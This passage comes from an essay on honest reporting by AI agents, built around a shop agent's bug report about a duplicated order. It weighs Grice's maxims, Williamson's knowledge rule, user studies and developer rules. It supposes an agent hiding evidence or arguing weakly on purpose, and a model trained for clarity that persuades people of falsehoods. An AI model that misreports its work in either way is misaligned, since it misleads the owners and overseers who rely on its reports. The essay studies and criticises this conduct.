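However, a false claim that readers want to believe can still get a high clarity score, and training for clarity could make a model better at persuading people of anything, true or false.

A developer could guard against this by testing clarity and belief separately. Readers of a report would say what the agent observed, what it thinks the cause is, and how likely they think it is to be right about the cause. The first two answers show whether the report was clear. The third shows whether readers came away with the right amount of confidence, so it would catch a report that is clear but convinces them of something false.

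The shop's agent could pass both parts with a report like this:

> Order 4417 appears in two workers' logs. I can think of two explanations. The system may have retried the order after the first worker timed out (about 60% likely), or both workers may have claimed it at the same moment (about 40%). If the first worker's log shows a timeout just before the second worker starts, the retry is the better explanation.

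This report is easy to understand, but it doesn't push the owner towards blaming the race condition. It also gives them a quick way to tell the two explanations apart.

In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, precise descriptions and accurate hedges together more than halved false acceptances, which suggests that readers can benefit from having both. A real model's hedges would be less accurate, though.

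Readers' impressions of clarity are not enough to judge a text by, because readers may not notice when something important is missing. Participants in the study by Sabouri and colleagues rated the advice that left out the decisive fact as one of the two easiest styles to understand. Readers of the vague biographies rated them about as complete and coherent as the originals.

### Is it honest to argue badly on purpose?

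The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people who cooperate in conversation follow a maxim of quality, under which they don't say what they believe to be false or what they lack enough evidence for. Do and Geyer use this maxim to justify hiding doubtful content. An agent that is 40% confident that a race condition is to blame would break the maxim by stating this flatly, but it could still say that the two workers "may have" claimed the same order, because it has enough evidence for that weaker claim.

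Grice also proposed a maxim of quantity, under which speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs. Listeners rely on this, so when an agent gives only a weak reason for its diagnosis, the owner will infer that it has no better one. If the agent left out order 4417 on purpose, that inference is false, even though every sentence in the report is true.

Timothy Williamson defends the stricter view that people should assert only what they know. Someone with a lottery ticket shouldn't say "my ticket lost" before hearing the result, although it almost certainly did. A model that followed this rule closely would have to hedge nearly everything it hadn't verified, and the hedges would stop helping overseers choose what to check. Other philosophers require only good enough evidence, and how much is enough may depend on the stakes. A developer who takes the second view still has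 to decide how sure a model must be before it drops the hedge, and should tell users what that threshold is.

Developers' published rules mostly favour writing that matches the model's confidence and oppose making it deliberately weak. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. It forbids creating false impressions through selective framing, even with true statements, and says Claude should generally avoid being deliberately vague. It also treats handing over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise as dishonest. A bug report that hid order 4417 to make a diagnosis look weak would probably break all of these rules.

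In 2024, the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI has revised the document since then. The ranking gives a model a reason to hedge when it may be wrong, but also a reason not to hedge when it is right. It doesn't support making the evidence for an answer look weaker than it is.

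The agent can honestly drop the word "clearly", a dramatic opening or the invented milliseconds, because none of them is evidence for the diagnosis. Order 4417 is weak evidence, so the honest way to keep the owner from giving it too much weight is to explain that a retry would leave the same trace, rather than omit it.

A report has to be short, so some omissions are harmless. An agent that read 3,000 log entries can't list them all. It should choose entries that give a fair picture of the evidence for and against its diagnosis, and the owner should be able to see the rest. The selection becomes misleading when the agent picks entries for their effect on what the owner believes, even if it is trying to make the owner more careful.

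It also matters whether users know about the policy. Sabouri and colleagues warn developers not to use deceptive styles without users' awareness and consent, even if those styles improve accuracy. People who discover the deception may stop trusting AI tools in general. The researchers suggest letting users choose a "reflection mode" instead, in which the system openly asks questions to make them think.

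A shop owner could likewise agree to receive only the agent's observations, with no argument for any diagnosis, until they had looked at the logs themselves. The agent would then withhold its argument openly, and the owner could ask for it at any time. The "[..]" in the shortened biographies similarly told readers that something was missing.

Hedging also works better when readers know that the model hedges only when it is unsure, whereas hiding good evidence works only while readers take the weak case at face value. Once the shop's owner knows that the agent hides good evidence, they will ask what it left out, and it will have to tell them about order 4417 anyway.
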